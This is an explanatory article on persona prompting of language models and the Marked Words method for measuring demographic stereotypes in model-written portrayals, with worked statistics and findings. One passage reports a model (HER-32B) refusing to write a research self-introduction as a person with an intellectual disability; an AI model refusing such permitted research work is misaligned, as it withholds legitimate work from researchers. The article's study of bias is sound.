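# Persona prompting of language models: asking a model to describe an imagined member of a demographic group

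## What a persona prompt is and where the practice came from

A persona prompt is an instruction to a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to imagine a person from a specified group and describe that person or speak as them. Researchers use these prompts to study how a model represents race, gender, age and other parts of identity. They collect many answers, compare them across groups, and sometimes also compare them with what people write when given the same task.

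*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) used such a prompt to ask GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to describe an Asian woman from the first-person perspective. The model wrote of almond-shaped eyes that "convey a sense of quiet strength and wisdom" and of irises that "seem to hold the stories and secrets of my ancestry". Asked in the same words for a White man, it wrote of skin that "sometimes reddens in the sun if I'm not careful with my sunscreen" and of light blue eyes that look brighter on sunny days. Both passages are about looks and neither contains an unkind word, but only the woman's passage links her appearance to her ancestry.

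The words "Asian woman" in the prompt are the group label. Cheng and colleagues call the resulting text a "persona", but that word could also mean the imagined person or the prompt. "Portrayal" is clearer, and it fits human-written text equally well.

### One answer among many

These prompts are zero-shot, meaning they contain no example answers. If a researcher first showed the model two sample portrayals that focused on hair and skin, a third that did the same would reveal little about the model. Without samples, anything in the portrayal that isn't in the prompt must come from the model.

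Few language models could describe an imagined person on request before 2022. A model trained only to continue text may follow a request with more requests of the same sort. Instruction tuning trains the model further, on answers that people wrote and on people's ratings of the model's own answers, so that it carries out requests. Cheng and colleagues tried a range of systems, and only four produced a coherent description of a single person: text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4, all from OpenAI. OPT and BLOOM, two large models trained only to continue text, could not. The smaller GPT-3.5 models also failed, so size probably mattered as well. Small models can now do it. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), models as small as Qwen3-4B, with about four billion parameters, write self-introductions for the people they are told to be.

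A model asked to describe an Asian woman writes the description one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, rather than looking up a stored one. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. Each draw depends on the text so far, so one early word can change the rest of the paragraph. The same prompt therefore yields a different portrayal each time, and each portrayal is one sample from a distribution.

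A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draws are. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens. At *T* = 1 the draws follow the model's own probabilities. Suppose that at this setting a model gives "petite" a probability of 0.8 and "tall" 0.2, with no other candidates. At *T* = 0.5 the probability of "petite" rises to about 0.94, and at *T* = 2 it falls to about 0.67. A researcher who samples at a low temperature will thus find a group's portrayals more alike than the model's own probabilities would make them. Cheng and colleagues chose a temperature of 1 for the sake of variety. They also cut GPT-4's answers off at 150 tokens, roughly a hundred words, and a portrayal that starts with the face may well stop before it gets to a job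 or a friend.

Because a model's responses vary randomly, claims about a group need many samples. If a word appears in 30 percent of all the portrayals a model might write of a group, the standard error on its observed share in 15 independent samples is about twelve percentage points, too large to tell that group from one with a share of 20 percent. With 90 samples, the standard error is about five points. Cheng and colleagues drew 15 samples for each of six prompt wordings, giving 90 portrayals per group from each model and 2,700 across fifteen groups and two models. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson collected 100 responses per group from each of four models for *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024).

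*The Chameleon's Limit* measured how much a model's portrayals of the same imagined person vary. Each model wrote three self-introductions per persona, and the analysis covered seven features of style, including length, hedging, first-person pronouns and emotional words. It used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in a feature that lies between personas rather than among the three texts for the same persona. The average was 0.33 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.51 for Qwen3-4B, so about two thirds of the variation in the Llama model's style was among texts for the same persona.

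### Stereotypes, marked groups and intersections

Random variation is one reason for caution about the two GPT-4 passages. Another is that it takes some theory to say what, if anything, is wrong with them. The usual criticism is stereotyping. Cheng and colleagues define a stereotype as a trait that research has shown to be widely associated with a group, in a way that reinforces existing social hierarchies. By this definition, even a flattering trait such as "quiet strength" can be a stereotype, whether or not it is common in the group. Researchers therefore need to know the associations and hierarchies of a particular society, which in the 2022 and 2023 studies was the United States.

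The contrast between the two passages also fits an old idea from linguistics. A form is marked when it carries something the plain form lacks, such as the -s on English plurals. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss took the idea beyond grammar in 1963, and in 1982 the linguist Linda Waugh extended it to social categories. She noted that masculinity tends to be the default gender, and that American texts typically mention a person's race only when the person is not White. A marked group is one whose identity speakers usually mention, as in "a woman surgeon", while an unmarked group is the one they have in mind when they say just "a surgeon".

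Which groups are unmarked depends on the place and the language. Cheng and colleagues treated "White" and "man" as the unmarked categories for English-language models, based on earlier studies of web text and of models trained on it. They had to choose these categories in advance because their method cannot be used to identify them.

Persona prompts do not quite fit this theory, because a researcher who wants a portrayal of a White man must write "White man", marking what speakers normally leave unmarked. Wang and colleagues point out that White people rarely mention their own race, because they see it as the norm, while people of other races may well mention it. Text that names Whiteness may therefore come disproportionately from people who are not White, and a model trained on it may have learned an outsider's picture. The portrayal of a "White man" is then an imperfect stand-in for the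 default person a model would describe if nobody mentioned race. Labelling both groups does make the comparison fair in one respect, since differences between the two portrayals cannot be due to only one prompt naming a race.

The example also varies both race and gender. An intersectional group is one defined by two or more attributes together, such as Black women. The idea comes from Black feminist writers, who argued that racism and sexism are intertwined, so that a Black woman may face treatment that neither Black men nor White women face. A researcher therefore cannot combine a model's portrayals of "a Black person" and "a woman" to get its portrayal of a Black woman, and needs separate prompts for that group. Cheng and colleagues crossed five racial or ethnic categories (Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern and White) with three genders (man, woman and nonbinary) to get their fifteen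 groups.

### Describing a person, answering a survey, playing a part

Researchers and companies also write "persona prompts" for other purposes, and results from one use do not automatically apply to another. In survey simulation, the model answers fixed questions as a member of a group. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses a template that instructs the model to "answer all questions as if you are" a member of some subgroup, such as "a person born and raised in the Federal Republic of Germany", and to keep as close as possible to what such a person would likely answer. Researchers can then compare the output with the answers of actual Germans. They have no comparable data for checking a self-description, because no poll records, for example, how often German women mention their eyes when describing themselves.

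Asking a model to answer as a member of a group can overlap with asking it to describe one. Wang and colleagues had models speak as members of sixteen groups and reply in free text to nine questions, including what it is like to be a woman in American society today. An answer to that question is close to a self-description, so this kind of evidence bears on portrayals far more directly than multiple-choice data do.

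A chatbot's "persona", on the other hand, usually means the character it keeps up throughout a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) covers both the default character, the helpful Assistant, and assigned roles such as psychologist or statistician. In one example, a model playing a statistician readily agrees that it is a large language model when asked. After the researchers steer it away from its Assistant character, it answers the same question with only a musing remark about "fascinating constructs". The paper examines how firmly the model keeps to a character, and no demographic group is involved.

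For portrayals, the model's default character, the Assistant, matters mainly when it interferes. HER-32B, one of the models in *The Chameleon's Limit*, sometimes refused to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing policies against stereotyped depictions of vulnerable groups. A researcher who gets such a refusal learns about the Assistant but not about how the model would have portrayed the person.

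### From invented users to imagined selves

One source of the word "persona" in this research is software design. In his 1999 book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, Alan Cooper used it for a hypothetical individual who represents the users of a product, and designers still work this way. According to Sethi, Salminen and colleagues (2025), a persona is usually a profile, and a key part of it is a short narrative about the invented user's needs, preferences and background. Human developers used to write these narratives, but language models increasingly do. The designer's persona and the researcher's portrayal have become much the same kind of text, and both make it difficult to decide what is typical of the many people that one invented person represents.

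The other source is sociolinguistics. In a 2015 study of how American politicians pronounce the sound *t*, Robert Podesva and colleagues treated a persona as something a speaker constructs in the moment, more malleable than an identity. Cheng and colleagues drew on both senses. Their imagined Asian woman is a hypothetical individual, like Cooper's user, and she exists only for one paragraph.

The experimental design comes from a different line of research, on detecting lies. In *Identity Deception Detection*, Pérez-Rosas, Davenport, Dai and colleagues (2017) gathered texts from 600 people who wrote both as themselves and under a portrayed identity, and built detectors for false claims about age and gender. The detectors were right up to 88 percent of the time. Evidently, posing as someone else affects people's wording in ways regular enough for a program to learn.

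Rada Mihalcea, who co-wrote that work, later applied the design to race with Kambhatla and Stewart in *Surfacing Racial Stereotypes through Identity Portrayal* (2022). They recruited Black and White crowdworkers in the United States, with an average age of 30, through the online platform Prolific. Each participant wrote once from their own perspective and once as a person of the other race but the same gender, so a White woman wrote as a Black woman. This produced four sets of texts: Black participants' descriptions of themselves, White participants' descriptions of themselves, White participants' portrayals of imagined Black people, and Black participants' portrayals of imagined White people.

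The appendix to *Marked Personas* reproduces the wording of both tasks. For the real identity, participants read only a request to describe themselves in a paragraph of at least five or six sentences. The request for the portrayed identity began "Imagine you are a White/Black man/woman, the same age as you" and asked for a first-person self-description of the same length. It also told participants that others would read the text and that "your goal is to convince them it was written from the perspective of" such a person "without saying so explicitly".

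Kambhatla and colleagues then trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort texts into categories, to tell real identities from portrayed ones. If a classifier can separate the two, the words it relies on show what people put in when they imagine someone of another race. Some of the most predictive features were known stereotypes. Generalizations and stereotypes also appeared to be more common among White participants than among Black participants, and the portrayals of imagined Black people contained the most of the four sets of texts.

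The wording of the tasks complicates the comparison between real and portrayed identities. Someone who has to convince strangers that they are reading a Black man's words, without being allowed to say so, will naturally use signs that strangers recognize, such as stereotypes. People who described themselves didn't have to convince anyone. Part of the gap between the two kinds of text may therefore come from the instruction rather than from ignorance of the other group. This objection applies less to the difference between Black and White participants, since both received the same instruction when they wrote as someone else. If the need to convince a reader were the whole explanation, the two groups would be expected to rely on stereotypes to a similar degree.

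In December 2022 Cheng and colleagues began giving the same task to language models. They used six wordings, including the original long instruction. Because that instruction arguably encourages stereotypes, they relied mainly on the five plainer wordings, the simplest of which only asked for a description of a person of a given race and gender. Parts of the original experiment do not carry over to a model. "The same age as you" has no meaning for it, and it has no race of its own, so every portrayal it writes is imagined. These portrayals can be compared with both people's accounts of themselves and their imitations of others, but only the people who wrote imitations had the same instruction to convince a reader.

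## How researchers find the words that set a group's portrayals apart

Cheng and colleagues counted words to make their findings depend less on what a reader expected. Someone who reads 2,700 portrayals looking for stereotypes will find some and will probably remember those best. Their method, Marked Words, compares the portrayals of a marked group with those of an unmarked group and lists the words that occur more often in the marked group's portrayals than chance would readily explain. The researcher doesn't need a list of known stereotypes, only to specify which group to study and which groups count as unmarked.

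### Collecting the texts

Three of the six prompts ask for a first-person text, including the long instruction first written for crowdworkers, and the other three ask for a description of somebody else. One prompt of each kind tells the model not to state the person's race and gender outright. Cheng and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in the distribution of top words across the six prompts, so they analysed the answers together.

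Cheng and colleagues collected 90 portrayals of each combination of race and gender from GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and, five months later in May 2023, another 90 from GPT-4. For each model, they pooled the portrayals of White people across three genders (270) and of men across five races (450), and used these two pools as the unmarked groups for comparison. They compared each racial group with White people, and women and nonbinary people with men. They compared each intersectional group, such as Black women, with both pools and kept only the words that set it apart from both.

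### From counts to z-scores

The statistics come from political science. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) looked for the words that separate Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches, with the abortion debates of 1999 and 2000 as their running example. They first showed the problems with simpler measures. Subtracting a word's share of one party's speeches from its share of the other's fills the top of the list with very common words, because they make up so much of any speech that a small random fluctuation produces a large difference. By this measure, "to" came out as Democratic and "the" as Republican. Ratios instead exaggerate rare words, which need only a few extra uses to reach an extreme ratio. The Republicans' odds of using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times the Democrats', which makes sense, but their odds of saying "April" were 7.4 times as high.

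The solution was to divide the logarithm of the ratio by a measure of its uncertainty, and to pull every word towards "no difference" unless there is enough text to support one. For a single word and two sets of texts, the calculation is

δ = ln[(*y*₁ + α)/(*n*₁ + α₀ − *y*₁ − α)] − ln[(*y*₂ + α)/(*n*₂ + α₀ − *y*₂ − α)]

variance ≈ 1/(*y*₁ + α) + 1/(*y*₂ + α)

*z* = δ/√variance

Here *y*₁ is the number of times the word occurs in the marked group's portrayals, and *n*₁ is the number of words in them. *y*₂ and *n*₂ are the same counts for the unmarked group. α is the word's weight, taken from a background collection of texts, and α₀ is the sum of these weights over the whole vocabulary. Each fraction is the word's odds, meaning its count divided by the count of all other words, with the background weights added to both counts. δ is the difference between the logarithms of these odds, and it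 is positive if the odds are higher for the marked group. *z* is δ divided by its standard error.

Statisticians call the background an informative Dirichlet prior. It works roughly as if each group's texts contained another α₀ words, with the word in question appearing α times among them. Adding the same text to both groups moves δ towards zero, and furthest for words with few real occurrences. In the Senate speeches, this removed "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" from the Republican top twenty and added words such as "infant" and "brutal". For the portrayals, Cheng and colleagues used the other texts in their dataset as the background.

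They called a word significant if its *z* was above 1.96. If both groups really used the word at the same rate, a value that high would occur by chance about once in forty comparisons.

In an invented example, the portrayals of Black women, of White people and of men each run to 10,000 words, with α = 10 and α₀ = 10,000. "Resilience" occurs 40 times for Black women and 5 times for White people. The two fractions are 50/19,950 and 15/19,985, which gives a δ of 1.21. The variance is 1/50 + 1/15, or about 0.087, and its square root is 0.29. Dividing 1.21 by 0.29 gives a *z* of about 4.1.

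| Word | Count for Black women | Compared with | Count there | δ | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| resilience | 40 | White people | 5 | 1.21 | 4.1 |
| resilience | 40 | men | 12 | 0.82 | 3.2 |
| confident | 20 | White people | 8 | 0.51 | 1.7 |

"Resilience" passes the test against both unmarked groups, so it is a marked word for Black women. "Confident" is two and a half times as common for Black women as for White people, but it still fails that comparison, so its count among men doesn't matter.

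Without the prior, the same counts would give "confident" a *z* of about 2.2, and the word would pass. Researchers do not agree on how strong the prior should be, so two teams could draw different word lists from the same texts. Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026), in *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, applied Marked Words to products that GPT-4o recommended for different groups, using prior weights that add up to just 1 over the whole vocabulary. A prior this weak barely changes any count, so "confident" would be a marked word under their version.

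A word can also pass both comparisons without being particular to Black women. For example, a word might occur 40 times per 10,000 words in the portrayals of Black people of every gender and never in anyone else's. It would easily pass the comparison with White people. Its rate among men of all five races would be only 8 per 10,000 words, because four fifths of those texts lack it, but it would still pass that comparison, with a *z* of about 3.7. To isolate what is specific to Black women, a researcher would have to compare their portrayals with those of Black men and White women.

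### Other measures on the same texts

Cheng and colleagues checked their lists with a classifier, as Kambhatla and colleagues had done for texts written by people. They first removed pronouns and explicit references to race, ethnicity and gender, then reduced each portrayal to the relative frequencies of its words. On 80 percent of the portrayals, they trained a support vector machine, a program that here learns one weight per word, to distinguish one group's portrayals from all the others. Its average accuracy on the remaining 20 percent was 0.96 for GPT-4 and 0.92 for GPT-3.5. The words with the largest weights formed a second list to compare with the marked words.

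These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because a classifier can score well by always answering no. Only one portrayal in fifteen describes a Black woman, so a program that always answered "not a Black woman" would be right 93 percent of the time. The same strategy would score 80 percent for a single race and 67 percent for a single gender. An average over all these tasks doesn't show how far the classifier beat this baseline on each. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) used the same one-against-all design on five newer open models and also found accuracies above 0.9, which should be read with the same caution. Xu and colleagues compared each marked group with a single reference group, so guessing would be right about half the time. Their classifier reached 0.98 for race but only 0.70 for gender, which clearly indicates that GPT-4o's recommendations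 differed far more by race than by gender.

Monroe and colleagues object to classifiers because they predict the group from the words, when in reality the group comes first and influences the words. There is also nothing to predict, because the researcher already knows the group. This is even truer for persona prompts than for senators, since the researcher typed the group label. The objection is a reason not to use a classifier's weights to measure how a group label changes the wording, but researchers can still use a classifier for the simpler task of testing whether the portrayals remain recognizable once the explicit identity words are removed.

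The other check was Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two word distributions are. If *P*(*i*) and *Q*(*i*) are the shares of word *i* in the two sets of texts, and *M*(*i*) is the average of the two shares, then

JSD = ½ Σ *P*(*i*) log₂[*P*(*i*)/*M*(*i*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*i*) log₂[*Q*(*i*)/*M*(*i*)]

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for sets with no word in common. Each word adds to the total, so a researcher can rank words by their contributions. In the invented example, "resilience" adds about 0.0011 to the divergence between Black women and White people, and "confident" adds about 0.0002. As Cheng and colleagues note, there is no comparable test of significance for this measure.

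The three methods largely agreed on the top words. Cheng and colleagues suspect this is partly because all the texts came from similar prompts and so had similar vocabularies. The methods also start from the same word counts, so their agreement mainly shows that the choice of formula mattered little. A new batch of portrayals, or different prompts, might still yield different words.

None of these measures captures the variety within a group. Portrayals of Black women could differ sharply from those of White people and still vary widely among themselves. To measure this variety, Lutz and colleagues used sentence embeddings, in which a separate model turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then averaged the distance between every two texts about the same group. A low average means that the portrayals of that group are much alike.

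A model's refusals distort the average distance because they closely resemble one another and differ from everything else. Lutz and colleagues therefore discarded refusals and answers in which the model spoke as an AI, and blanked out identity words that the model had repeated from the prompt. Even after this cleaning, an average distance has no obviously right value. It becomes informative when a researcher compares groups, prompts or models, or compares a model's texts with people's.

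### Where the word lists can mislead

Marked Words finds differences in word frequency, which do not always reflect stereotypes. GPT-4's list for Asian people includes "an", presumably because English requires it before "Asian". Lutz and colleagues use the number of marked words as a rough index of bias, but acknowledge that not every marked word is tied to a stereotype. Cheng and colleagues used the social science literature on each group to decide which words were. This is a sensible way to interpret the lists, but it reintroduces some of the reader's judgement that counting was meant to limit.

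Another option is to ask people outside the research team which associations are harmful. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and the researchers recorded which other attributes the models added. They found about 1,500 statistically over-represented associations. They then asked 247 people in Britain whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, with about eight people judging each one. Of the associations the models produced, 15 percent counted as harmful, meaning that the median rating was at least 4 out of 5. Many of the rest were harmless, such as the link between being old and being retired. The result suggests that statistical significance alone is a poor guide to harm, although the threshold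 was deliberately strict and British raters may miss what an association means in Hindi or Arabic.

The number of marked words also depends on the amount of text. Suppose the researcher in the invented example doubles the number of portrayals and "confident" keeps the same rates, so that it now appears 40 times in one set of 20,000 words and 16 times in the other. With the prior unchanged, its *z* rises from 1.7 to 2.7 and it becomes a marked word, although the model has not changed.

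*Marked Pedagogies* shows the same effect in real data. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on the same school essays, varied how the prompt described the student, and used Marked Words to compare the comments. The share of each comparison's top twenty words that were significant levelled off at around 90 percent with 300 essays and reached 100 percent with 600. They reasonably concluded that 600 essays were enough for their purpose. The trend also means that counts of marked words cannot be fairly compared between studies of different sizes, or between groups whose portrayals differ much in length.

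Small samples can hide real differences. Xu and colleagues found no marked words for Latino consumers. They suggest that GPT-4o may have no specific bias here, or that its training data under-represents the group. But they had only 15 answers for each combination of race and gender, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

More text does not guarantee that a list of marked words will apply to other topics. Tan and colleagues split their essays by topic, one about community service and one about a landform on Mars, and compared the top words for each. The two topics shared 63 to 72 percent of the words for descriptions of a student's achievement, learning needs or motivation, but only 24 to 38 percent for race and gender. The comparison counted near-synonyms as different words, which explains some of the mismatches, but a list for a racial group still seems to depend a good deal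 on what the model was writing about.

Testing many words also produces false positives. A vocabulary of 3,000 words means 3,000 comparisons, and at a false positive rate of one in forty, about 75 words would pass by chance even if the groups did not differ. A strong prior lowers that number, and so does requiring a word to pass against two unmarked groups. But both comparisons use the same portrayals of Black women, so a word that is frequent in those texts by chance is more likely to pass both. The 1.96 threshold does not adjust for the size of the vocabulary. Le Jeune and colleagues used a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of tests. They also required a minimum effect size, counting an added attribute only if it was at least twice as common with the fixed attribute as in the stories overall.

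The formula also treats every word as an independent draw, but a portrayal that mentions resilience once is likely to mention it again. Forty occurrences spread over 40 portrayals are therefore much better evidence than 40 occurrences in a dozen. When words cluster like this, the formula underestimates the uncertainty and *z* comes out too high. Researchers can check for this by repeatedly drawing whole portrayals at random from the collection and recalculating *z* each time.

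Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Monroe and colleagues say that their *z*-scores don't provide a clear line between the words that matter and the rest. For researchers who need a short list, they offer a second method, which uses a differently shaped prior to set most words' differences to exactly zero. In senators' speeches congratulating home-state sports teams, where nobody would expect a partisan divide, this method found only a handful of words that differed between the parties, and the differences were tiny.

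The word lists also depend on which groups the researcher chose in advance as unmarked, because every marked word is marked relative to White people or to men. An alternative is to compare with a prompt that names no group. Tan and colleagues did this for students with a learning disability, comparing the feedback written for them with feedback on the same essays when the prompt gave no information about the student. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) likewise divides a word's probability for a given group by its probability when the prompt names none. Researchers who use this method don't have to guess which group is the default, but a difference may come from naming any group at all, a problem they would avoid by naming a group in both prompts.

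Finally, counting single words reveals little about plot or tone. Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write stories. In one, a Black woman named Delilah Washington overcomes her colleagues' prejudice and wins a promotion that usually went to White men. In another, a White man named Jack saves up, travels the world and comes home changed. Readers will notice that her story is about obstacles and his is about freedom, but the only significant words for stories about Black women were "her", "she", "black" and "Sheila". Counting single words also cannot distinguish "confident" from "not confident". Le Jeune and colleagues partly get around these problems by having other language models read each story and fill in a profile of the main character, so that a job or an income level counts however the story words it. This captures more of the content but relies on another model's reading of the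 story.

### Comparison with older tests

Before persona prompts, most tests of stereotyping in language models used stereotypes that researchers had chosen in advance. The simplest method is to count words from a fixed list. Cheng and colleagues tried this with lists of Black and White stereotypes that the psychologists Negin Ghavami and Letitia Anne Peplau had published in 2013. GPT-3.5's portrayals of White people contained more words from the Black list than its portrayals of Black people did, because the list includes "tall" and "athletic", which GPT-3.5 also used for White people. A fixed list also misses any stereotypes its compilers left out.

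The CrowS-Pairs benchmark gives a model two nearly identical sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and checks which the model rates as more probable. StereoSet similarly has models choose between stereotyped and other continuations. People wrote the sentences for both benchmarks, so adding a new group means writing new sentences about it.

In *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models*, Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2022) proposed five criteria for comparing such tests: whether a test extends easily to new groups, whether it is based on social science, how much of the range of possible stereotypes it covers, whether it gives the model natural text, and whether it finds specific stereotypes or only abstract ones. Their own Sensitivity Test uses templates such as "The [group] is …" and 16 pairs of opposite traits from social psychology, such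 as powerless and powerful. It measures how much the model's last layer must change for a given trait to become its top prediction for the blank. The table also includes an embedding association test, which measures how close a model's internal representations of group words are to those of trait words.

| Test | Extends to new groups | Basis in social science | Covers the range | Natural text | Specific stereotypes |
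|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Embedding association test | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Sensitivity Test | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Marked Personas | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

The ratings in the last two rows come from the teams that built the tests, and a yes or no hides differences of degree, but the trade-offs are real. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their traits cover nearly the whole range only because they are as general as "repellent", and that such traits cannot express a particular image like that of the angry Black woman. Marked Words can pick up particular images, but only those that appear in the texts it analyzes. The model may still produce a stereotype missing from the list of marked words when given a different prompt.

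Some fixed tests are also too easy for newer models. Claude Opus scores 99.7 percent on BBQ, a set of questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers. In May 2026 Le Jeune and colleagues reported that all 23 models they tested, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, still produced stories with harmful associations, between 20 and 45 different ones per model. Most of these associations can be detected only across many stories, because a single story about a Jewish banker isn't evidence of a pattern.

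## What the portrayals say about each group

In the portrayals that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in 2022 and 2023, the words that distinguished White people were mostly about colouring, such as "blue", "fair" and "blonde". The words for the other groups were also often about looks, but often about character, culture and religion too. The table shows a selection from the lists Cheng and colleagues published, leaving out pronouns and group names.

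| Group | Significant in both models | GPT-4 only | GPT-3.5 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people | blue, fair, blonde, pale | freckles, hazel, rosy, could, might | good |
| Black women | beautiful, strength | resilience, braids, crown, gravity | resilient |
| Asian women | petite, almond-shaped | delicate, silky, golden | none |
| Latina women | vibrant | curvaceous, curves, rhythm | none |
| Middle Eastern people | faith, religious, headscarf, beard | desert, ancient, modesty | family, heritage |
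| Nonbinary people | gender, identity, norms, pronouns | journey, defy, transcends | acceptance, rights, advocate |

Some entries make sense only in context. "Gravity" probably comes from descriptions of hair. In one GPT-4 portrayal, a Black woman's coils form a "gravity-defying halo", and she calls her hair a crown "passed down to me from generations of strong Black women". "Keffiyeh", the name of a Middle Eastern headdress, marks both Middle Eastern people and men of all five races taken together, presumably because GPT-4 described so many of its Middle Eastern men as wearing one. GPT-4 described a Middle Eastern nonbinary person's eyeliner as "a nod to ancient Egyptian royalty" and their hair as like "the swirling sands of the desert".

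GPT-4's list for White people includes "could", "might", "or", "can" and "vary". Such words allow for variation, as in saying that someone's eyes could be blue, green or hazel. ChatGPT's list for White people, from May 2023, likewise has "or", "may" and "depending". These models seem to have allowed for variety more readily when they described White people.

ChatGPT's lists also include more detail about people's lives, perhaps because they come from only two of the six prompt wordings, including the long one that asks for a full paragraph. Its words for White people include "hiking", "fishing", "golf" and "marketing". For Black people they include "challenges", "racism" and "discrimination", and for Asian people "discipline", "parents" and "education".

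### Favourable words that confine

The portrayals are almost never unkind. Eleven words from Ghavami and Peplau's stereotype lists, including "criminal", "lazy" and "violent", did not occur in the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 texts at all. Cheng and colleagues also measured tone with VADER, a program that looks up words in a dictionary of positive and negative ratings. It adds up the ratings, with some adjustments for things like negation, and converts the sum *s* into a score between −1 and 1:

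score = *s*/√(*s*² + 15)

GPT-4's portrayals scored 0.83 on average and GPT-3.5's scored 0.93. The formula rises steeply at first and then flattens out, so four words rated +2, with nothing negative, are enough to score 0.90. These averages therefore mean that a typical portrayal contained several favourable words and few unfavourable ones. The marked words averaged only 0.05 and none was negative, so most were neutral descriptions and a smaller number were compliments such as "strong" and "beautiful".

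Cheng and colleagues argue that compliments can do harm, and their main example is "resilience". Across the models they tested, "resilient" and "resilience" appeared mostly in portrayals of Black women and other women of colour. Psychologists have linked the ideal of the Strong Black Woman to distress, poor health and suicidal behaviour. A political objection is that praising people for withstanding hardship makes the hardship seem normal and takes attention away from its causes. On positive stereotypes more generally, they cite 2015 work by Czopp and colleagues. Some workplace discrimination takes the form of unwelcome compliments, and equal opportunity programmes have overlooked certain ethnic groups, perhaps because people assume those groups are already doing well.

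Research on Down syndrome shows more clearly that praise and exclusion can coexist. As Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, people often describe children with the condition as friendly, affectionate and cheerful. Yet many who find the children pleasant and cooperative hesitate to have them in regular classrooms. The favourable description also limits the children to a narrow range of emotions.

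All this evidence concerns beliefs people hold about one another. None of it measures how reading a model's portrayal affects someone, and a link between an ideal and poor health does not prove that the ideal caused the poor health. The research makes harm from these portrayals plausible, but the size of that harm is unknown.

### Identity, exoticism and reversed stereotypes

A second criticism is that the portrayals treat identity as the main fact about a person. GPT-3.5's words for White people include "good", and its words for men include "friendly" and "casually". The words for several other racial groups instead include "culture", "heritage", "proud" and "traditional", and those for nonbinary people are overwhelmingly about gender. Cheng and colleagues call this essentializing, or reducing a person to a fixed set of group traits. They allow that the many negations in the lists for nonbinary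 people, such as "not", "neither" and "nor", may simply echo the "non" in the label.

Kotek, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency when they asked GPT-3.5 to suggest jobs. For White men, it suggested jobs such as accountant, lawyer, farmer and chef. For Black trans women, most of its suggestions were about identity or activism, such as diversity consultant, counsellor for LGBTQ+ youth and community organizer for trans rights. Annotators found a diversity-related stereotype in 40 percent of answers about Black people, compared with 21 percent for White people and 14 percent when the prompt gave no race. The gap is large, but the exact figures are somewhat uncertain because only one annotator judged each answer.

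The third pattern is exoticism. "Petite", "smooth" and "almond-shaped" recall a long history of Western films and books that present Asian women as submissive and sexually available. For Latina women, "vibrant", "rhythm" and "curvaceous" fit what media scholars call tropicalism, which portrays a varied population as alike by associating it with bright colours, dance music and brown skin. Cheng and colleagues connect the Asian and Middle Eastern portrayals to Orientalism, Edward Said's term for romantic and inaccurate pictures of the East that helped justify imperial rule.

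Some words reverse an old stereotype. In GPT-3.5's portrayals, "independent" was a marked word only for women and "leader" only for Black people. Both models' lists for nonbinary people include "embrace" and "authentic", though nonbinary people have often suffered for expressing themselves. One Asian woman in GPT-3.5's portrayals calls herself "quiet and unassuming" and then a fierce defender of minority rights, repeating the stereotype before contradicting it. Cheng and colleagues suspect that these words result from OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias, but the company had not published enough about its methods for them to check.

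Their objection to reversed stereotypes draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 argument that listeners expect speakers to mention only what is relevant. If a writer calls women independent but never says so of men, readers may conclude that independence is unusual in women. This reasoning depends on the word never being used for other groups, but a word can count as marked if it is only less common in descriptions of them.

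### What a sceptic can answer

Many of the words are plain description. The prompts ask the model to describe someone, "coily" is an ordinary term for a hair texture, and many Middle Eastern women do wear headscarves. Cheng and colleagues reply that the words used for White people are more objective, whereas "petite" and "curvy" have meaning only in relation to a White norm. This reply is weak because "tall", on the list for men, is just as relative. A better reason to object to "petite" is how Western media have historically portrayed Asian women, but that reason does not apply to every word on the lists.

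Members of these groups also use some of these words to describe themselves. Many Black women are proud to call themselves strong, and American campaigners against hair discrimination named their legislation the CROWN Act. But a woman who calls herself resilient is presumably drawing on her own life. A model has no such basis for repeatedly giving this trait to imagined Black women and rarely to White men. The seriousness of the problem depends on whether the model uses the word more often than Black women do, which cannot be determined by comparing the model's texts with one another.

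A sceptic can also apply Grice's argument to the prompt. Someone who asks for a description of "an Asian woman" rather than "a woman" has made race relevant, so a cooperative answer will address it. This probably explains part of the emphasis on identity, but not why naming race leads to ancestry and heritage in one portrayal and sunscreen in another, when both prompts named it the same way.

### The same groups in stories

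Cheng and colleagues also collected 30 stories for each of the fifteen groups to test whether the patterns extend beyond self-descriptions. They used two prompts that asked only for a story about, for example, a Latina woman. The words that distinguished the groups were mostly names, such as "John" and "Megan" in stories about White people and "Mei", "Juan" and "Fatima" in stories about other groups. Apart from names and group labels, the few distinctive words for the unmarked groups were neutral ones such as "town" and "shop".

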